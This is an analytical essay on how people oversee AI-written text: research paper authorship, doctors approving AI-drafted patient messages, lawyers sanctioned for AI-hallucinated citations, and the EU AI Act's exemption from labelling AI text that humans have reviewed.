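*Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel discussion among journal editors at a statistics conference in August 2026. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, warned that an AI-written proof may be confidently written yet contain an error that authors and reviewers both miss. An audience member suggested using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Minge Xie, who edits a data science journal, thought it might help, but Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* wondered whether an AI checker would repeat the mistake of the AI system that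 wrote the proof.

Albert's worry is justified for systems like the Automated Reviewer but not for Lean's kernel, an ordinary program that does not use AI. The worry also applies to translating a theorem into Lean, which an AI system may also do. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore become a different claim, and Lean may correctly verify a theorem that the author did not intend.

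A signatory can rely on the proof assistant's kernel to check the steps of a proof, but must still read the formal statement, the definitions behind it and any assumptions the proof adds. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. The signatory could then vouch for the theorem without being able to explain why it is true. They would need a fuller understanding to defend the paper's other claims, such as that the method is new or will help with related problems.

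### Whether anyone must be able to justify the whole paper

The editors on the panel disagreed about whether AI systems should supply research ideas, but they agreed that authors must understand and be able to defend their work. Mirończuk calls this ability "authorial warrant" in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026). An author has warrant for a claim if they can understand, justify and defend it without treating the AI system's output as sufficient reason to believe it. They don't have to be able to produce the result from scratch.

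The amount of checking needed depends on what the author delegated. Mirończuk considers the help routine if an AI system suggests 50 possible references and the author assesses each one. But if the author lets the system decide which sources are credible, its output shapes what the paper claims, and the author needs some independent basis for accepting it. Mirończuk doesn't forbid this kind of delegation but expects more evaluation.

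In 2025, the philosopher Neil Levy challenged the usual reason for excluding AI systems from authorship, which is that they cannot answer for a paper. By Mirończuk's account, Levy argues that large human collaborations often include nobody who can answer for the whole paper. A statistician may be unable to defend the laboratory work, and a laboratory scientist may not follow the statistics, yet journals accept both as authors. If human authors don't have to answer for a whole paper, an AI system's inability to do so cannot be enough to exclude it.

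Levy seems right about large collaborations, and the ICMJE's accountability criterion already allows for them. But AI systems and specialists aren't in the same position, because a statistician can at least answer for the statistics.

One option Levy considers is to make each contributor responsible only for their own part, and Mirończuk adopts it. Every claim then needs a person who can defend it, but no single person has to defend them all. Mirończuk gives two reasons why an AI system cannot fill this role. The first, that it cannot understand or justify claims, may be hard to maintain as systems get better at explaining their results. The second, that it cannot bear responsibility, is stronger. If a paper turns out to be wrong, a journal can hold a person to a promise to correct it, and an employer can discipline a person who refuses.

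Dividing responsibility by claim makes sense for a team whose members did different parts of the work. But some errors appear only when someone puts the parts together, as with the pattern of suicidal events across the centres in Study 329. At least one person should therefore answer for the paper's main conclusion and for how the parts support it.

The rule is much less helpful to someone who signs an AI-written paper alone. There is no human statistician to answer for the statistical claims, so the signatory must answer for every claim in the paper. Anyone who wanted to sign the AI Scientist's workshop paper would have had to defend its test of the network, which would have meant examining how the code made the test examples. A signatory unable to do that could have recruited a colleague who could, or removed the claim.

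Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, proposes checkpoints for the most important decisions. At each checkpoint, a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result and take responsibility for correcting it. For a research paper, these decisions might include the choice of test and the interpretation of the results. Ye does not ask for a record of every prompt, which may be impossible to provide. An audience member at the editors' panel had consulted many AI models in about a hundred exchanges and could no longer reconstruct them all. Such an author could still defend the final model by explaining its assumptions and showing how they had tested it. But people can sign off at a checkpoint as carelessly as they approve a manuscript, so someone would sometimes have to ask them for the explanation.

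### Project Rachel and identifiers for AI authors

People can ask for an explanation only if they know whom to ask. Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) describe in *Project Rachel* how they created an AI academic called Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". From March 2025 they published more than ten AI-written papers under that name, including one about ghost authorship. Each paper carried a standard statement that described Rachel So as an "AI scientist" but did not name the three people who ran the project.

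In August 2025 the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that no such person existed. The team behind the name declined. Later that month a student at a Swedish university cited one of the Rachel So papers in a bachelor's thesis.

Journals and preprint servers ban AI authors, so the Project Rachel team put the papers on an ordinary website, where Google Scholar indexed them. Because the team never submitted a paper, the project didn't test whether journals would notice an AI-written submission. The review invitation suggests that an editor chose a reviewer without reading their work closely, since any of the papers would have revealed that Rachel So was an AI, but it is a single invitation. Monperrus and colleagues concede that the disclosure inside the papers did not appear on the Google Scholar profile, and they chose not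 to tell the editor.

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes giving each AI author a permanent identifier, modelled on ORCID, the system that gives human researchers a unique number. A public record would list the AI model and its version, the date of creation and at least one human operator, who would have to log in with their own ORCID account to register the AI. Publishers could include the identifier in a paper's catalogue data so that databases could label or filter AI-written work. A prototype exists.

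The link to an operator is the most useful part, because a reader who found an error in one of Rachel So's papers could see at once who was responsible. The link would not show that the operator had read the paper or could defend it. An operator can register an AI author in good faith and then publish hundreds of papers that nobody has checked.

Vidal and Monperrus also argue that identifiers would make disclosure enforceable without relying on authors to comply voluntarily. This seems too optimistic, because someone who wants to hide an AI system's work can submit the paper under their own name. Identifiers would mainly help with openly AI-written research, which journals that ban AI authors will not publish under an AI system's name anyway.

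## Doctors who approve patient messages drafted by AI

Someone who signs an AI-written research paper may have neither the data nor the expertise to check it. A doctor who approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient usually has both, as well as the authority to rewrite or delete the draft, but finding time to check it is harder. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, and office visits rose too.

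A patient writes through an online portal, perhaps about a test result or a new symptom, and a language model drafts a reply. The clinician can edit the draft, send it as it is, or ignore it and write their own. The message always goes out under the clinician's name. More than 100 health systems already use AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Patients may act on the advice the same day, so a doctor may have little time to correct a mistake.

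### Four faulty drafts

In a 2025 simulation for the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch the mistakes in such drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained serious errors:

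- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

For each faulty draft, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix the problem, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five doctors noticed the problem with the sick child, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors still said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

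These figures also show that editing a draft is poor evidence of having checked it. At least 13 doctors left each error in, but at most nine sent that draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft without correcting the error. Many edits have little to do with accuracy. In the interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described trimming wordy drafts and replacing informal language so that their notes would "look professional". A hospital that counted every edited draft as reviewed would overestimate how often its doctors checked drafts.

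### From composing to objecting

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review also describes the mammogram experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%, while the most experienced group dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

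A written draft can mislead similarly because it changes what the doctor has to do. A doctor replying to a worried parent without a draft has to work out what might be wrong with the child. With a draft about stomach viruses, the doctor only has to decide whether to object to it, and everything it says about stomach viruses may be true even if the child has something else. To find that error, the doctor has to reread the parent's message and make the diagnosis independently, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

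Doctors may also let a draft stand unless they find a serious error. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing drafts from the model GPT-4o. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". The difference may not matter much, but patients who receive the message will assume that one week is their surgeon's own advice.

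Biro and colleagues suggest that another cause was doctors growing less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch. More than one in five drafts in the simulation contained a serious error, and doctors would have even less reason to expect one if it appeared only once in every few hundred drafts.

Training doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. The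 trial also did not compare bad advice with no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) made that comparison in a survey of 259 US clinicians, whose treatment decisions were worse with a wrong AI prediction than on their own.

### Drafts in daily use

In practice, clinicians ignore many of the drafts. At a large health system in New York, 75 staff used 19.4% of them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at a Dutch hospital used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Clinicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept 86% of its words on average. They may still have checked it, since a good draft needs few changes.

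*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) gives reason to doubt that clinicians screen out the dangerous drafts, even though they ignore most drafts. The researchers expected clinicians to reject obviously flawed drafts but thought subtle errors of reasoning might go unnoticed. When they ran an AI error-checker on real drafts, those that clinicians had used did contain relatively more of the subtle errors, such as failing to refer an urgent problem or to tell the patient when to seek help. The checker also makes mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern fits what happened with the sick child in the simulation.

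The largest study of whether AI drafts save time covers 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, reports that patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply after the hospital introduced the tool, but 29.5% less when the clinician used the draft. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Patients' waiting times are also weak evidence of how long clinicians spent reading the drafts.

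Other studies found that drafts saved little or no time. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians wrote faster with a draft but read for longer before acting, so their total inbox time stayed about the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors changed only about 8.3% of the text in 24 AI-drafted reports, yet saved no time because they still had to check all of it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, which concluded that fixing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. These results are disappointing for hospitals that bought the tools to save time, but somewhat reassuring about oversight, because proper checking takes time.

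Doctors spend much of their editing time on routine matters. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall. If other staff handled appointments, doctors would probably have more time for the messages where a mistake could hurt someone.

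### Errors in AI-drafted notes

Clinicians also sign notes that AI "scribes" draft by listening to a consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, none of which a clinician had corrected, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure, most often a missing or wrong detail about medicines or allergies. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A doctor who had made the call would know that no examination took place, but would have to read that part of the note to catch the error.

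Doctors do correct important details in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found changes to drug names, dosing frequency and the affected side of the body. With older speech-recognition software, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to the review *For the record*. One reason may be that doctors who dictate a note already know what it should contain and only have to compare the text with what they said. A doctor reading an AI-drafted reply has no version of their own to compare it with.

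### Warnings and other aids

Some researchers have tried using a second AI system to do the checking. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers usually identified the worse note when the error was something added or altered, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. Doctors may not share this weakness. Those in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but four faulty drafts are too few to be sure.

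The checkers improved when they had to list every fact from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If doctors took the lack of a warning to mean that a note was complete, they would miss most of the omissions.

A warning might still help a doctor who keeps reading. In a small experiment reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed AI-written summaries with and without flags on sentences that the AI might have wrongly left out. The flags raised the share of important missing content that surfaced during review from 50.4% to 79.0%. But all three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and nobody graded the summaries they produced, so it is unclear how much of the missing content they put back.

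Another option is to withhold the AI's output when it is likely to be wrong. In the survey of 259 clinicians, researchers tested this by hiding the wrong predictions. Accuracy recovered, but clinicians became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A messaging tool that drafted no reply to the most worrying messages could have the same problem unless it explained why.

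### Whether drafts reduce errors overall

Biro's simulation shows that doctors can miss dangerous errors in a draft, but it does not show that they would have done better without one, because no matched group answered the same 18 messages unaided. If ten of 20 such doctors would have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug without a draft, the draft would account for about five of the 15 failures. The study was also small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would come to harm, which may have made them less careful. Newer models would probably make fewer errors than those used for the 2025 drafts, but that would not make doctors better at spotting the remaining ones.

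Sharma and colleagues did include answers that surgeons wrote unaided. Their surgeons answered 144 questions in three ways, and other surgeons rated the answers without knowing which method produced each one.

| | Writing unaided | Editing a draft | Telling the AI what to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
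| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |

Answers based on drafts were safer, more accurate and more complete than those the surgeons wrote unaided, even though the surgeons left most drafts unchanged. The timings imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, which is enough to read 60 words but not to look much up. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the drafts, because the questions were common ones with standard answers and there was no patient record to consult. Many of the unaided answers were also very short, and a surgeon who has to type every word may leave out a warning that they would give in person.

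Evidence from radiology is similar. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from an AI draft wrote reports with an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for colleagues who wrote unaided about the same patients. A senior radiologist corrected every report before it was used, a safeguard that patient messages normally lack.

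*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that gave clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics advice through the patient's electronic record. Reviewers found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record. In 118 encounters, the clinician's initial notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version. By that count the tool did more good than harm, though the totals do not show whether the two sets of risks were equally serious. These clinicians had written initial notes before they saw the advice, and they still accepted more than half of the harmful recommendations.

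Whether drafts reduce errors depends on how often they are wrong, how often doctors miss the error, and how often doctors err unaided. Suppose doctors make a serious error in 3% of the replies they write themselves. If they miss two-thirds of the errors in drafts, as in Biro's simulation, using drafts leads to fewer serious errors as long as less than 4.5% of drafts contain one, because two-thirds of 4.5% is 3%. If doctors stopped checking altogether, the limit would fall to 3%. The calculation assumes that doctors use every draft and add no errors of their own, and that errors in drafts are as harmful as those doctors make unaided.

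Researchers could measure the real error rates by randomly assigning ordinary patient messages to doctors who write unaided or doctors who edit drafts. Reviewers with access to the patients' records, but unaware of how each reply was written, would then count the serious errors. They should also grade the unedited drafts, to show how much the doctors' review added. The trial would need many thousands of messages, because emergencies like the child's are rare and errors in them could easily be lost in an average over routine questions. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial in Kyoto that compared unaided writing, edited drafts and unedited drafts, but only 17 doctors completed it and the patient records were simulated. Planting errors in drafts would show how often doctors miss a mistake, but not how often real drafts contain one. Hospitals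 could also use planted errors for routine audits.

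## Lawyers who sign court filings written by AI

A lawyer's brief, a written argument to a judge, also goes to opposing lawyers whose job is to find fault with it, whereas a patient usually cannot recognise bad advice from a doctor. Briefs rely on citations to earlier court decisions, and AI systems sometimes invent these citations, as they do references in research papers. Judges have therefore had to decide many times what a person should do before signing text that an AI system helped to write.

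### What the signature certifies

In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every motion or other paper, or the party must if they have no lawyer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it.

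The rule once stated that a signature also certified that the signer had read the paper. Its drafters later removed that sentence as unnecessary. According to their note, reproduced in Crushendo's study guide *Rule 11*, the other duties "obviously require" reading the paper first.

A lawyer breaks Rule 11 by signing an unread brief. The rule is stricter than the ICMJE's final approval criterion, which an author can meet without opening the file. But it does not require lawyers to be right. A judge can reject an argument without punishing the lawyer who made it, as long as the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry.

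Lawyers can delegate research to an assistant or an AI system, but not the duty to verify it. In a 1989 case, long before chatbots could do legal research, the Supreme Court treated that duty as one the signer cannot delegate.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the court filings while Schwartz did the legal work.

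According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz's usual research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". He asked it for decisions that supported his argument, and the document he wrote cited six that did not exist. LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. He had read it for "flow" and grammar but had looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

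Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. The judge could not find the cases either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, but he put together excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. By Schwartz's account, LoDuca "looked it over, and he signed it".

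LoDuca could have caught the problem at that point without any research. The *Varghese* excerpt starts with a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

In late May, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT. In June the judge questioned both men under oath and then fined them and their firm $5,000. The ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K, judge says* that they also had to write to each judge falsely credited with one of the fake decisions.

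Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had given shifting accounts of his research, and LoDuca had falsely claimed to be on vacation to get more time. Castel wrote that the case would have looked "quite different" if they had told the truth in March or April. The decision is therefore a poor guide to how courts treat someone who signs carelessly but admits the mistake at once.

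### Five lawyers and one unchecked brief

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a federal court case in Kansas, deals with a filing that a lawyer prepared with ChatGPT. Lexos had sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the appearance of a computer's cursor. Overstock asked the court to exclude the evidence of Lexos's technical expert, who had left out part of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, one of Lexos's lawyers, wrote the reply in summer 2025, while his mother and aunt were dying. He used ChatGPT to find cases for it, partly by telling it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour.

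The court listed eleven errors in the brief. One of the cases it cited did not exist. Most of the others were real, but the brief attributed invented quotations to them or misdescribed their rulings. In one, an appeals court had approved the exclusion of expert evidence that relied on a wrong reading of a patent, which was the opposite of what Lexos needed. Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table.

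Five lawyers signed the brief. Only Seth knew that ChatGPT had been used, but the court held that all five had broken Rule 11 because none of them had checked the citations.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Wrote it and did not tell the others about ChatGPT | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the court, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
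| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Did not read it | $3,000 and an order to set up checks at his firm |
| Kenneth Kula, senior lawyer | Did not read it | $3,000 |
| David Cooper, local lawyer | Read it on the day it was due, checked no citations and filed it | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, junior lawyer | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | None |

(Cooper's fine follows from the $12,000 total in Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).)

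Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI. The court was unimpressed because the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and the firm had no procedure for checking what he sent. The court also wrote that Joe and Kula could easily have avoided the risk because "they did not have to sign the documents". A professor whom a drug company invites to be an author can likewise decline.

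The court spared Doell because his superiors had neither asked nor expected him to check the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience. That seems fair, since he had little authority to delay the brief. Cooper's lighter fine is harder to justify by the quality of his review. He read every page, but he could not tell from reading alone that a plausible quotation was false. But he apologised and described new checks at his firm, whereas Joe and Kula accepted no responsibility.

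Kansas judges can punish a signer for carelessness alone. But the federal appeals court in New York now requires proof of bad faith if the judge raises the matter and the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the filing. An honest lawyer who signed a colleague's unchecked brief might escape punishment there.

A federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, was tougher on signatories in *Johnson v. Dunn*. In July 2025 she removed three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow from the case for five false citations in two motions. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case* reports that one of them, Matthew Reeves, had used ChatGPT, another had helped with the drafting, and the third led their practice group. Manasco did not hold two other signatories responsible. She also spared the firm, which had made reasonable efforts to prevent such mistakes, but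 its repeated warnings counted against the lawyers she removed. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) quotes her as saying that the lapse called for "more than a fine and reprimand".

### Why false citations come to light

Lawyers gain by exposing an opponent's false citation, because the judge may then strike out the argument that depends on it. In a 2025 case against Walmart, the defence lawyers searched two commercial legal databases, the federal courts' records and Google for the cases the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited. According to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*, they found some of them only on ChatGPT. Patients have no one to check citations for them, and a journal's peer reviewers have no comparable reason to look up every reference.

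Court decisions also have standard citations, so anyone can look up the volume and page to see whether the case is there. Checking a doctor's message about a sick child, by contrast, may require a new diagnosis.

A judge can then make the signer explain, as a federal appeals court in the South did in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Chief Judge Elrod, 2026). A lower court had punished a lawyer for failing to investigate a client's claims before suing. Heather Hersh, from the same firm, signed a brief in his defence that contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements.

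When the judges asked how she had checked the brief, Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". They asked which ones, searched the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. Hersh admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and said it had only helped organise her arguments. She never described any steps to verify the brief, so the judges concluded that she had taken none and ordered her to pay $2,500. A medical journal has much less power to get an answer, and the editor investigating the glyphosate review received no reply when he wrote to its surviving author.

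Courts still miss some errors. Overstock's lawyers identified the errors in Lexos's brief soon after Cooper filed it, but the judge learned of them only months later, when she turned to the motions. Elrod also warns that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases. Looking up the citation won't expose these. Someone has to read the decision, and if the opponent has no lawyer, the judge may have to do it.

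### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material an AI system had made up. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, although he makes some exceptions at his discretion. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of British cases also includes suspected ones. It reached 100 cases in October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

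The database therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and searches, and his coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. The database also counts a decision about one false quotation the same as a decision about sixteen.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. The database listed 239 US cases involving lawyers when Elrod consulted it in February 2026.

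### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

Newspapers around the world covered the *Mata* fine, but false citations became far more common afterwards. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Manasco concluded that fines and reprimands were not deterring lawyers, and Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

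Sanctions may have made many lawyers more careful even though the number of cases involving false citations rose. More lawyers were using AI, and more opponents and judges knew to check for its mistakes. If AI-assisted briefs tripled while these cases doubled, the risk per brief would have fallen by a third. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the actual rate is unknown.

The count began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline, though it could still be good news for the judges. He also thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

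Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. His total now includes 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of December 2025. If he is still finding decisions from the third quarter at a similar rate, that quarter may turn out no better than the first. The figures also lag behind lawyers' behaviour. The Kansas court, for example, ruled in February 2026 on a brief from the previous July. If AI systems now invent fewer cases but still misquote real ones, opponents may also be missing more of the errors.

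A better test would check a random sample of briefs every few months, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would also help, because people without lawyers have no licence to lose and are less likely to have heard about the fines.

Penalties have grown. The Kansas court found that most earlier penalties ranged from $500 to $31,000, but UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an order to pay more than $55,000 in an opponent's legal fees. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, question whether harsh sanctions are justified when false citations typically do little substantive harm, and want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. They are right about the distinction, but the harm is often small only because an opponent or a judge did the checking the signer skipped,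 and it seems reasonable to make the signer pay for that work.

Some courts have considered asking lawyers for a separate statement about their use of AI. Elrod's court proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its output, but dropped the idea because existing rules already required accuracy. The Kansas federal court's *Standing Order 26-01 Use of AI* (2026) lets judges demand a sworn statement that the filer personally verified every authority. A lawyer who signed one would find it harder to claim afterwards that checking was a colleague's job. Still, LoDuca swore to the truth of a document whose cases he had never looked up, so a careless lawyer may well sign this statement without checking either.

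### Deloitte's partial refund

Outside court, the only remedy may be a refund. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report it had prepared for the Australian government, partly with AI. The report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A lawyer who put the same quotation in a brief could have faced questions under oath and a personal fine.

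A refund gives a firm some reason to check its work, and it is a suitable remedy for a client who paid for careful research and did not get it. Courts sometimes take similar steps. Charlotin lists a November 2025 case in which a court in Darmstadt, Germany, cut an expert's fee to nothing over fabricated material. But a partial refund lets the firm keep the rest of its fee and does not require any individual to explain who checked the report. It also does nothing for members of the public who relied on the report.

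*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes similar failings at another large consulting firm. When a firm publishes a report for general readers instead of selling it, there is no client to complain or be owed a refund, and no opponent who could win a case by checking the references.

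## The European Union's labelling exemption for AI text reviewed by humans

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to label text they generate or alter with AI if they publish it to inform the public "on matters of public interest". This may include a consulting firm's AI-written report for general readers. Organisations do not need to label text that has had human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

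Under the exemption, a publisher may leave the label off an AI-written article if an editor properly examined it, but breaks the law by doing so if the editor only clicked "approve". Medical journals, by contrast, require authors to declare AI help however carefully they checked the text.

Publishers have an incentive to claim the exemption, because a label may put readers off and they can say a review took place without paying staff to do a proper one. The day after the rule took effect, Montti's *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (2026) explained how website publishers might qualify. Some media companies will claim the exemption almost automatically. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* points out that a company that declares its editorial oversight under another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act, in effect claims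 this exemption too.

### Who must label what

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, interpret "public interest" broadly to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and scientific developments, among other subjects. An AI-generated newspaper summary of a town council's decision and a lifestyle website's AI-altered article about diets and disease both need labels unless someone reviews them. A fantasy novel does not need a label. Neither does a doctor's AI-drafted reply to one patient, because private correspondence does not count as published.

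The labelling duty falls on the organisation that decides to use the AI system. The Commission does not treat employees who follow the organisation's instructions as separately responsible, so an authority would fine a newspaper, not the editor who approved its articles without reading them. The Kansas court, by contrast, held each of the five lawyers who signed Lexos's brief responsible for their own signature.

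### What counts as a review

Under section 6.2.3 of the guidelines, publishers can meet the review condition through either human review or editorial control. Human review means a "deliberate examination of the substance" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement of the subject, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor-in-chief, or someone in a similar position, has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance of a text and uses it in practice.

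The reviewer does not have to be a journalist or to be independent. In the Commission's examples, a public official approves safety warnings, and a listed company's compliance staff review its sustainability report. Careful reviewers inside a company may remove factual errors but leave in a one-sided selection of evidence. Wyeth's marketing department also reviewed the articles Wyeth commissioned.

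Correcting spelling and grammar, having an editorial policy, running an automated check or approving a text "without substantive engagement" is not enough to qualify for the exemption. The Commission gives the example of articles that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human corrects the grammar. Such a check does not establish whether the claims are true. Peter LoDuca's review of the *Mata* filing, which he read for "flow" and grammar, would not have qualified.

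The Commission covers a reviewer's competence and authority fairly well, and its fact-checking minimum implies some access to the evidence. But it sets no minimum time for the review. It also gives academic peer review as an example of human review, although peer reviewers seldom check every fact and, as Zhao and colleagues found, let most invented references through. An authority that took the fact-checking minimum literally would have to reject much ordinary peer review.

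Editorial control may be the easier condition to meet. The Commission calls fact-checking a minimum only for human review. Under editorial control, it mentions fact-checking as one of the grounds on which an editor may approve or reject a text. A publisher could argue that an editor who reads every article and can block any of them has control without checking each claim. The Commission excludes cursory approval, which weakens that argument, but it does not specify how much engagement is enough. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) calls the threshold vague. Krisztina Rozgonyi, a researcher it consulted, thinks regular professional editing meets it, though small outlets may have to put their policies in writing.

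The final guidelines are stricter about review than the draft that the European Commission (2026) published in May, which did not set fact-checking as a minimum requirement or rule out automated review. The draft used an AI-altered academic paper on diets as an example of text that could need a label, and the final version changed the paper to the lifestyle-website article. This change does not clearly exempt research papers, because scientific developments still count as matters of public interest.

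### AI changes after approval

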